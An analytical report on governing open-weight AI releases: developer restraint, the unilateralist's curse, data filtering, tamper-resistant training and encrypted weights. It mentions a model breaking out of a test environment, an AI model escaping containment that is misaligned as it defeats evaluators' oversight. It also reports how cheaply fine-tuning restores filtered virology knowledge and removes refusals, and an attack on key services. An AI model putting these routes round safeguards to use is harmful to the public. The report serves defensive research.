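The firms' reasons for doing this are less clear. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models were approaching the point where their cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, could do real harm. Ding and Anderson also connect the changes with a draft export ban that China's Ministry of Commerce announced in October, which would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, thinks the government increasingly regards strong cyber models as strategic assets. Moonshot AI also had to answer for Kimi K3, which had broken out of a test environment at AISI.

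The dates fit more than one explanation. Tencent released Hy4 only weeks after the draft ban, so it may have been responding to the government, but it may also have begun the work earlier. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 came in August, two months before the draft, so the draft cannot explain the whole trend. Alibaba also had a commercial motive, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay someone to run it. Inc. Russia similarly writes that if DeepSeek kept its best models closed, its business customers would either depend more on its cloud service or turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others.

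How long the restraint lasts depends partly on why the firms adopted it. If they feared their government, their caution could disappear when its policy changed, and it would not influence developers elsewhere. If they expected one another to be careful, a single firm that resumed publishing could end the restraint. If a Chinese firm kept withholding weights after the government had dropped its draft, that would be good evidence of a norm.

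### The case for open weights and Anthropic's reply

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 defending open weights had 77 signatories within three days, according to PPC Land. It followed the release of Kimi K3 and reports that the Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese models. OpenAI and Meta signed, but Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

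Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s. Its signatories argue that most people then believed software would improve only if companies controlled the code, yet open-source software now supports most of the internet and much of the US government's work. The comparison is a fair reminder that shared tools can benefit far more people than their makers expected, but it fits dangerous abilities less well. When programmers find a flaw in open-source software, they can publish a fix that most users want to install. An attacker who wants a model to write exploits will keep the old copy rather than install a version that has lost that ability.

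Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement that Anthropic published. He denied that the company had ever asked for a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He worried most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well, as it did with Covid vaccines. He wanted developers to settle such questions by testing before release, and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also proposed measures to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and to stop large-scale distillation.

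Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep smaller competitors out. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it odd that AI companies object to others copying their models' outputs when they have been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It adds that keeping AI from China may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument, and that OpenAI's closed models caused the break-in at Hugging Face. These objections weaken the case for Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation, but not the point about biology, which would hold no matter who made it.

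The two sides disagree less about voluntary restraint than their exchange suggests. The letter was an appeal to policymakers, and a company could sign it and still keep its own strongest model closed, as OpenAI does. Amodei's proposal for testing does not specify what a developer should do after a bad result.

Tiered release tries to compromise between withholding and publishing weights. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, described a range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from a fully closed model through hosted access and an API to downloadable weights and full openness. A developer could publish most of its models and give only vetted researchers and defenders access to the most dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In a staged release, the developer instead widens access over time and usually ends by publishing the weights.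 Z.AI used the interval before it published GLM-5.3 to warn organisations about weaknesses in their systems. That helps with software, which its owners can repair in weeks, but the same interval would achieve much less against a biological threat if Amodei is right about how long defences take.

### The most optimistic developer decides

The sum for five developers who might misjudge their models works for any number. If ten could each release a dangerous model, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is:

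1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

With fifty such developers the chance would be 92%. The calculation does not assume that any of them is reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of people who all want to do good and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if they think it would. The outcome then depends on whoever has the most favourable estimate, and in a large group that estimate is likely to be too favourable, which is the problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

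They recommend that people in such a position be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. One of several ways they describe to achieve this is for members of the group to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. AI developers could, for example, exchange test results on unreleased models, although companies guard such information, and competition law may make them wary of agreeing with rivals about what to sell.

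A developer that cannot talk to the others can correct its own judgement. It should reason that if it is the only one inclined to publish, it has probably overlooked something. The size of the correction follows from the numbers above. To bring the group's risk down to 5%, each of the ten would need a chance p of wrongly publishing such that:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.005

Each developer would have to be wrong about one time in 200 instead of one in 20. If errors of judgement follow a normal distribution, a developer could achieve this by publishing only when its estimate of the benefits exceeds its estimate of the harms by at least 0.9 standard deviations or so of its usual error. This extra caution would rarely keep a good model from the public. If a model's benefits exceeded its harms by as much as the dangerous model's harms exceeded its benefits, each developer would publish it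 about three times in four, down from 95%, and at least one of the ten would almost certainly do so.

The developers could also defer to the group, for example by publishing only when most of them approve. If each of the ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a model, the chance that six or more would do so is about three in a million. However, every developer would have to accept being overruled, and firms that compete for customers might vote against a rival's model for selfish reasons.

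### Are the decisions independent?

Real developers' judgments are linked because they use many of the same tests, read the same research and, in China, may work from the same risk framework. If a shared test misses a danger, several developers will miss it together. Suppose a shared mistake leads all ten to publish 3% of the time, and separate mistakes account for the rest of each developer's 5% risk. The chance of at least one release is then about 21%, compared with 40% if all their mistakes were separate. It would be 5% if the developers always made the same decision.

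Shared mistakes make the sum less alarming, but they also make majority voting less effective. When the common test fails, all ten developers vote in favour, so the chance of a wrong majority can't fall below 3%, compared with three in a million if their mistakes were independent. A group that relies on pooled judgement should therefore want its members to use different tests.

Competition can also raise each developer's chance of publishing above 5% before anyone has published, because a developer that expects a rival to publish soon has less reason to wait. After the first release, others may follow because the harm seems already done. These later releases do not change the chance that at least one developer publishes, but they can make a dangerous ability cheaper and easier to use.

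Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose that one has a 32% chance of publishing and the other nine have 2% each. The average is still 5%, and the chance of at least one release is 43%. Halving the risk at the nine careful firms would lower that figure only to 38%, while making the careless firm as careful as the rest would lower it to 18%. Agreements are easiest to reach among firms that already take safety seriously, but in this example they reduce the risk much less than improving the careless firm would.

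### How a failing norm shows

A model's classification can reveal a problem before the model is released. DeepSeek would be following its policy as written if it moved a model from L3 to L1 after a rival published a stronger one, but outsiders would have more reason to be suspicious if it did so after changing the tests or the reference models. To tell which had happened, they would need the company to publish the level it assigned, the date and the models it used for comparison. Its policy, however, keeps at least the record of the safety margin internal.

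Missing test reports are easier to notice. When DeepSeek released v3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that the company did not seem to have run any safety tests beforehand. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis later counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for about 31 of them (3.6%), according to the Bulgarian article. Some of the other models may have been minor variants, and a firm can test a model without publishing the results. Even so, publishing results was too rare for anyone to have treated one missing report as a breach. DeepSeek has promised a model card for every general-purpose release, which gives outsiders a standard to hold it to.

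A developer may also justify a release by pointing to a rival's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and assess that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such a clause stops the least careful firm from taking all the customers, but it also lets one firm's lapse lead others to relax their safeguards. Two developers with similar clauses could each cite the other's latest model and relax their safeguards in turn without breaking their own rules. An outside evaluator could expose this pattern by running the same tests on every new open model and publishing the scores next to each company's stated reasons for release.

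## Removing dangerous capabilities before release

A developer can try to remove or weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it. DeepSeek's policy allows for removing such abilities, and Tencent and Moonshot AI weakened the cyber skills of recent models. How long the change lasts depends on how the developer altered the weights.

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. It can also train the model for tamper resistance, so that later fine-tuning does not easily bring back harmful behaviour. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model that knows nothing about viruses may still try to answer every question about them.

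All three methods build the limit into the weights, so it is copied along with the model, unlike a separate filter or monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends such methods mainly against accidents and unskilled users. Its researchers rated careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open models. They called these ratings best guesses. The institute had also helped run the main experiment on filtering training data.

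### Filtering the training data

For that experiment, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with certain biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material.

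As a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, the researchers tried to remove related facts about virology, genetic engineering and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves. They measured what remained with WMDP-Bio, an existing set of multiple-choice questions.

The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searches every training document for key terms, which a language model listed from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects, and flags any document with at least two of them. In the second, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples reads the flagged documents and decides which ones concern the unwanted subjects. A hospital's advice on hygiene, for example, might mention pathogens several times and still stay in the training data. The second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

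The stronger version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged. That was 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the last. The weaker version did the same in the first phase but used both stages in the last phase, where it removed only 4.96%.

When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading. They cautioned that removing so much text might still affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

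They then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (weight updates) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as long as with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of unwanted subjects. Training on text unrelated to biology also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models none of the missing biology.

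Measured against the original training, the attack was tiny:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many, because a person who can run a hundred can usually run thousands more. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the compute. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. If so, a filter would protect best against the misuse of knowledge that is also scarce outside the model.

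### When the prompt contains the missing knowledge

A model can use information it never learned in training if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one along with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the supplied text, so combining it with filtering covered more cases than either method alone. None of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with a helpful text.

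The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text can also read it without a model. This argument is good when the danger lies in a single fact, but less convincing when a novice has fifty papers and needs help understanding and combining them. The experiment did not measure that kind of help, because the summaries made the answers easy even for non-experts.

In addition to filtering, the team tried training models on false biology, using another AI model to introduce errors into the scientific documents. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

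### Filtering larger models

A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how the effect of data filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove a model's knowledge of it while leaving its knowledge of biology intact.

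They also removed individual tokens, whereas O'Brien's team had removed whole documents. Radford had seen why this was useful in earlier work on GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Deleting every page with a French phrase would have also removed a lot of useful English text.

The largest of their models had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text equally well. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, it needed about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and were not noticeably worse in other subjects.

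The factor of 7,000 measures how far filtering held back the original learning, not how much harder it would be to restore the knowledge later. Rathi and Radford report a smaller advantage against restoration, with filtering about ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for making a finished model forget.

They also found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This eases a worry about combining the methods, which is that a model might not recognise a question it ought to refuse if it has never read about the subject.

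### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Some developers have already published filtered models. Evo 2, for example, is an open model that predicts the effects of changes in a DNA sequence and writes new sequences. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, so that it would not help people design human viruses.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained a version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. They then tested whether it could predict which mutations help the Covid virus escape immunity, although that virus was not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59. The original Evo 2 did no better than chance, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Retraining had therefore recovered some of the ability that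 filtering was meant to remove, but only weakly. To save computing, the team had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once, so a better-equipped group might have recovered more.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining quickly improved the model on an unseen virus species if the new data included other species from the same genus. Retraining helped much less with an unseen genus, and in one of two cases hardly at all. Leaving only a short list of dangerous species out of the training data would therefore achieve little.

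The same team compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Retraining raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without a filter, though a perfect match would be 1. Even before retraining, the filtered model's internal calculations contained some information about mutations and about how deadly a virus is.

Neither group could compare Evo 2 with a version that had learned from the missing viruses. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with smaller models of proteins, which they trained from scratch both with and without viral data. Between the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 3 billion, the correlation with measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one:

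0.071 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 36%

For other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement. So the filter was selective, and it mattered more in larger models.

It was also cheap to undo. At the prices the researchers assumed, restoring the performance of the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, cost at most $79, compared with about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and little more than $1 for one with 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising with size at the same rate, a model 100 times the size of their largest would cost about 460 times as much to restore, or roughly $36,000, which a small company could pay.

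They also found, more hopefully, that removing one family of viruses from the data had little effect on the model's performance on the others, which suggests that the model needs data on a particular family to do well with it. Restricting access to the most dangerous data might therefore help a filter last. However, most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, and *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but doesn't block it. GovAI also warns that language models can help people remove these safeguards, which would make the need for technical skill less of a barrier.

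Black and colleagues note that weaker performance on viruses could hold back work on vaccines. The low cost of restoring the data would help here, because a vaccine laboratory with its own data and some expertise could retrain the model. The filter may therefore delay the laboratory's work more than it limits what the laboratory can do.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for fine-tuning that has not happened yet. One of the best-known methods, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats a cycle. The training program simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and measures how well the altered version performs on the dangerous subject. It then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. Because a ruined model would also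 resist retraining, the program has to protect useful abilities at the same time. In simplified form, it tries to minimise:

a × (harmful ability after the simulated attack) + b × (loss of useful ability)

A high value of a favours resistance over usefulness, and a high value of b does the opposite.

TAR has to simulate a new attack for every adjustment of the weights, so simulating long attacks takes a great deal of compute, while an attacker has to run only one attack. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

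### Testing many models in the same way

Researchers had tested such defences with different attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied one procedure to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences such as TAR. It tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, from well-meant fine-tuning to deliberate attacks.

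An altered model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well poses little threat. The team therefore counted a result only if the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, one model appeared highly harmful even though its score on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%.

The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74. In a smaller trial, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

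TAR lowered the model's worst score from 0.88 without the defence to 0.76 with it. But even before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues themselves applied TAR to three models, it reduced average harmfulness after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

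These results concern refusal, and they show that a developer should expect refusals to disappear once the weights are public. The high scores do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because *TamperBench* did not include models with filtered training data. Its harmfulness score would also be a poor measure of such models, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still give a specific and convincing answer that is wrong.

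### Stronger defences and their limits

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), written mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, proposes a less compute-intensive way to prepare models for long finetuning attacks. The method, PATCHER, simulates an attack of several hundred steps, records how the attack changed the model's weights, and reuses that record for many defensive adjustments before simulating another attack.

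In the main test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters protected by PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18% of one set of requests after tampering, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training. When the attacker's examples came from an unfamiliar collection, the figures were 71% with PATCHER and 76% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker used more examples. Its inventors ran these tests themselves, and earlier defences have done poorly in independent tests.

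The inventors also offer some theory on why longer simulations help. A defender estimates which change to the weights would best protect the model after an attack. If σ is the relative error in that estimate, then under their assumptions:

σ ≤ η × [M₁ × T + M₂ × G × (T − S)] + smaller terms

T is the length of the real attack in steps, S is the length of the simulated attack, and η is the step size. M₁, M₂ and G are constants that describe how the model's errors change as the weights move. Lengthening the simulation brings S closer to T and shrinks the last part of the bracket. But the part with M₁ × T remains even when S equals T, and it grows with T, so the guarantee is weaker for longer attacks. The attacker chooses T after the defender has finished.

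The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a defence may do better than that limit. The formula also assumes that the defender knows which data the attacker will use. In the experiments, the benefit of longer simulations levelled off after about 300 steps. The researchers suggest this may be because real attacks used different data from the simulated ones.

No defence can make restoring an ability harder than training a new model, because an attacker can always do that instead. Present filters fall far short of this limit. The protein models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens of retraining, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion used in their original training.

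### Which dangers a developer can filter out

Filtering suits knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it works on precise scientific facts, and that it does not work on general tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abusive text to avoid producing it.

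Dangerous knowledge in biology looks fairly separable from the rest. Rathi and Radford removed medicine while largely sparing biology, so developers may be able to remove specialised virology and keep other biology. They would still have to decide what to remove, since a paper on how a virus spreads may be useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

Hacking skills are harder to filter out because they overlap with the programming skills customers want. A developer could delete hacking tutorials and attack code from the training data, but a model might still work out an attack from its general ability to understand programs, find errors and test its own work. Models also improve at programming by practising tasks, which filtering the data would not prevent. The filtering experiments of O'Brien, Rathi and Maiwald and their colleagues all dealt with biology or medicine, so they don't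 show how well filtering would work for hacking. The reduced cyber skills of Tencent's and Moonshot AI's models would be reassuring only if they stayed low after someone had retrained the models.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which training directs knowledge of a dangerous subject into a small group of weights that the developer deletes before release. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users, such as security teams, and publish the reduced one. But the developer would still have to distinguish dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge during training, and hacking is difficult to filter because that distinction is hard to make.

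### How a weak defence can look strong

The inventors of a defence are often the first to test it, but they are seldom the best people to break it. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and found that developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other teams' tests the best defences lasted only several hundred. Developers of competing defences are not neutral testers either. In PATCHER's main test, the model defended with TAR gave harmful answers to 91% of requests, far more than one with ordinary safety training, but PATCHER's inventors had chosen the settings for both.

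A mild test can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, with few training steps and few harmful examples. Against that attack, Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of the defences they tried in this way scored at least 0.82.

Flawed test questions can also make results misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could get 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would get 25%. A filtered model could therefore appear to know biology when it had only learned patterns in how answers are written. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

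Large developers say they filter dangerous material from their training data, but according to the same researchers, none had published precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results. An outsider who finds that such a model lacks knowledge of virology cannot tell whether retraining would restore it. O'Brien's team published its models, so others can try to retrain them. A commercial developer could let independent testers retrain its model before release, as OpenAI's own staff did with gpt-oss, and withhold the weights if the missing ability came back too easily.

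## Encrypting weights and sharing the keys

A person can undo a limit built into a model only if they can read and change its weights. A developer can prevent this by distributing the weights only in encrypted form. Anyone can still copy the file, but it is useless without a key, which the developer gives only to machines or people that meet its conditions.

### What users give up

The chipmaker NVIDIA offers encrypted weights as an alternative to an API or open weights. In its design, customers run the model on their own premises but cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot see the customers' requests.

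Some companies already offer closed models this way. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google was supplying Gemini 2.5 for use in customers' own data centres, on chips that keep data encrypted during processing. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use the same technology to protect proprietary weights. Customers could never freely download these models, so the examples don't show whether people would accept encryption in place of an open release.

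Encryption would take away much of what users can do with open weights. Anyone with ordinary open weights can run the model on any suitable computer, study how it works inside, fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with other models and pass it on. They can also keep using it after the developer has closed down or changed its terms. With encrypted weights, they need an approved chip, approved software and a key service that is still running. Some fine-tuning may be possible, since NVIDIA mentions encrypted fine-tuning data in its description of Gemini on customers' premises, but the provider decides what kind. A hospital could still process patient records in its own building. Researchers who study a model's weights would need special permission, and a small firm could not build an independent product on them.

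### Splitting a key

If one company holds the key, that company is a central party, and one theft or policy change there can release the model. Threshold key-sharing keeps the weights in one encrypted file but divides the key among several holders, so that a set number of them must combine their parts to use it.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each holder a point on a curve. If two holders are required, the curve is a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

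To hide the number 7, for example, someone picks a random slope, here 3, and works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 17)

Three holders each receive one point:

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, f(3) = 16

The secret is f(0), the value where the line starts. Any two holders can work it out:

- From f(1) and f(2), the slope is 13 − 10 = 3, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.
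- From f(1) and f(3), the slope is (16 − 10) ÷ 2 = 3, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.
- From f(2) and f(3), the slope is 16 − 13 = 3, and the secret is 13 − 2 × 3 = 7.

A holder who knows only that f(1) = 10 learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all remain equally likely. A real key is a much larger number and needs a larger prime than 17. To require five holders, the scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

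Whoever splits a key this way knows the whole key. A developer that keeps a copy of it, or of the unencrypted weights, does not need the other holders' consent to use the model. It can promise to delete both, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that it did.

### Five holders out of nine

Imagine that nine organisations hold one share each and that any five can release the key. If a thief has a 10% chance of obtaining each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting exactly five is:

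126 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.083%

The factor of 126 is the number of ways to choose five holders from nine. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine holders brings the total to about 0.09%, compared with 10% if one organisation held the whole key.

Absences can block a legitimate decision in the same way. The group cannot act if five or more holders are missing, so if each is absent 10% of the time, the chance is again about 0.09%. The two figures match because five is a bare majority of nine. A different threshold makes one risk smaller and the other larger:

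| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that absences block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |

Seven may be the better choice for a dangerous model, because a group that falls short can try again the next day, while nobody can recall a key. The delay would still matter to a defender under attack, as Hugging Face was in July 2026.

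These figures assume that the holders are independent. Suppose five of the nine work for the same company, and a thief who breaks into it gets all five shares. A 10% chance of a break-in is then a 10% chance that the key is stolen, however well the other four holders protect their shares. If the five are also absent together 10% of the time, the chance of a blocked decision rises to 10% too. If only four holders work at the company, the thief needs one more share from the other five, and the chance of theft is still about 4%.

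Shared software has a similar effect. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw exposes all nine shares, the total risk rises from 0.09% to about 1.1%. A group would therefore do better to choose holders with different employers, governments and computer systems than to add more holders from the same organisation.

Holders can also collude. Five conspirators have the same power as a legitimate quorum, and if they can combine their shares in private, they need not leave any trace. A consensus protocol that records the group's votes would not expose them, because they would combine their shares without voting.

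Stolen shares can also accumulate over the years. Shamir suggests replacing the shares regularly by drawing a new curve through the same secret. In the small example, the new line could be 7 + 5x, which gives shares of 12, 0 and 5. A thief who combined the old first share, 10, with the new second share, 0, would calculate a secret of 3 instead of 7.

Replacing the shares regularly can make theft of the key much less likely. If each of the nine holders has a 10% chance of having its share stolen each year and the shares never change, a thief has about an 83% chance of collecting five within ten years. Replacing the shares every year lowers that chance to about 0.9%. The holders also have to destroy their old shares, because five old ones still reveal the key.

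### How a chip can run a model without revealing it

A quorum decides when to release a key, but whoever receives the key can decrypt the weights and copy them. Cryptographers can avoid this by computing on data without revealing it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that firms already use one such method to sign cryptocurrency transactions without assembling the signing key. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, however, the leading system takes about five minutes per token, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours.

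Practical systems instead decrypt the weights inside a protected area of a chip, known as a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that such an area keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Even the computer's operating system cannot look inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to use one for an AI model:

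1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them wherever it likes. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The computer that will run the model loads a small program into the protected area. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the protected area.
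4. The hardware signs a document that contains the hash and the public key. This is the attestation, a cryptographic proof of what software the chip is running.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program uses its private key to recover the key to the weights, decrypts them inside the protected area and runs the model. Only the answers leave.

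Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. Some GPUs can decrypt the weights themselves, while others receive them from the main processor over an encrypted connection. According to Allen and colleagues, NVIDIA's version slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and has almost no effect on one with 70 billion.

Consumer devices often lack a protected GPU. *Amulet* (2025) proposes disguising the weights inside a small protected area and letting an ordinary GPU calculate with the disguised version. The protected area then converts the results back. *CryptoTensors* (2025) is simpler to use because opening a model in its encrypted file format requires only Python. However, someone who controls an ordinary computer and has a valid key could probably copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

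A developer could also put a filter for harmful requests inside the approved program. Removing the filter would change the hash, so the key service would refuse to send the key. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that protected hardware could take over some of the governance of open-weight models.

The privacy that attracts customers also makes misuse harder to notice. A developer that cannot see a customer's requests would have to rely on the filter or on reports of suspicious use from the approved program. Customers might reasonably object to those reports.

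### Who still needs to be trusted

Attestation replaces trust in the customer with trust in several other parties. For one commercial service, Cohere's *Security Model* lists the makers of the main processor and the GPU, and the company that checks the attestations. Allen and colleagues point out that a chipmaker secretly working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a false protected area. People with physical access to the hardware have also breached such protections, a particular concern when customers keep the machines.

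The approved program needs checking too, because it handles the decrypted weights and could leak them by mistake or by design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read its source code and build the program independently. If all the builds are identical, nobody has added anything to the version the chip runs.

The key service may be the weakest part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights and changes the rules so that the service decrypts the weights for the attacker. The attacker would not need to break the chip's protection. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring a quorum to approve any change to the rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load a very dangerous model.

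Their paper is a design guide, and *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises it for offering only a high-level overview and no software that others could deploy.

### What OML has built and what it proposes

In *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), researchers from the Sentient Foundation and several American universities set out a more ambitious plan. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". People would download a model and run it on their own computers, but it would work properly only if the owner approved each request.

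In the ideal version, the user sends the owner a code derived from the request. If the owner approves, it returns a token that works only for that request. Without a valid token, the model gives a poor answer. The code can hide the request from the owner, which protects the user's privacy. But the owner then cannot refuse a request for being dangerous and can only decide whether to trust the user.

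A simple check at the start of the program would fail, because anyone with the code could delete it. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to attempt this, but the only one they have implemented, OML 1.0, has no such check.

| Version | Status | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| OML 1.0: secret fingerprints | Implemented and tested | Companies that run the model sign a licence and fear losing a deposit |
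| Protected chip | Proposed | The hardware is sound and its maker is honest |
| Disguised software | Proposed | Attackers fail to find and remove the check |
| Calculation on encrypted data | Proposed, but too slow for large language models | Certain mathematical problems are hard, and the owner decrypts every answer |
| Combination of methods | Proposed | The assumptions behind each part hold |

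Cheng and colleagues thought the protected-chip version unsuitable for large models because suitable GPUs were not yet on sale. NVIDIA now sells them, which largely removes that obstacle.

OML 1.0 gives users fully usable weights. Before release, the owner trains the model to give particular answers to secret questions, known as fingerprints. Companies that offer the model to the public agree to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send them the secret questions. A company loses money if its service gives the secret answer and the company has not reported the request.

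If a company fails to report a share α of its requests, the chance that it escapes n independent tests is:

(1 − α)^n

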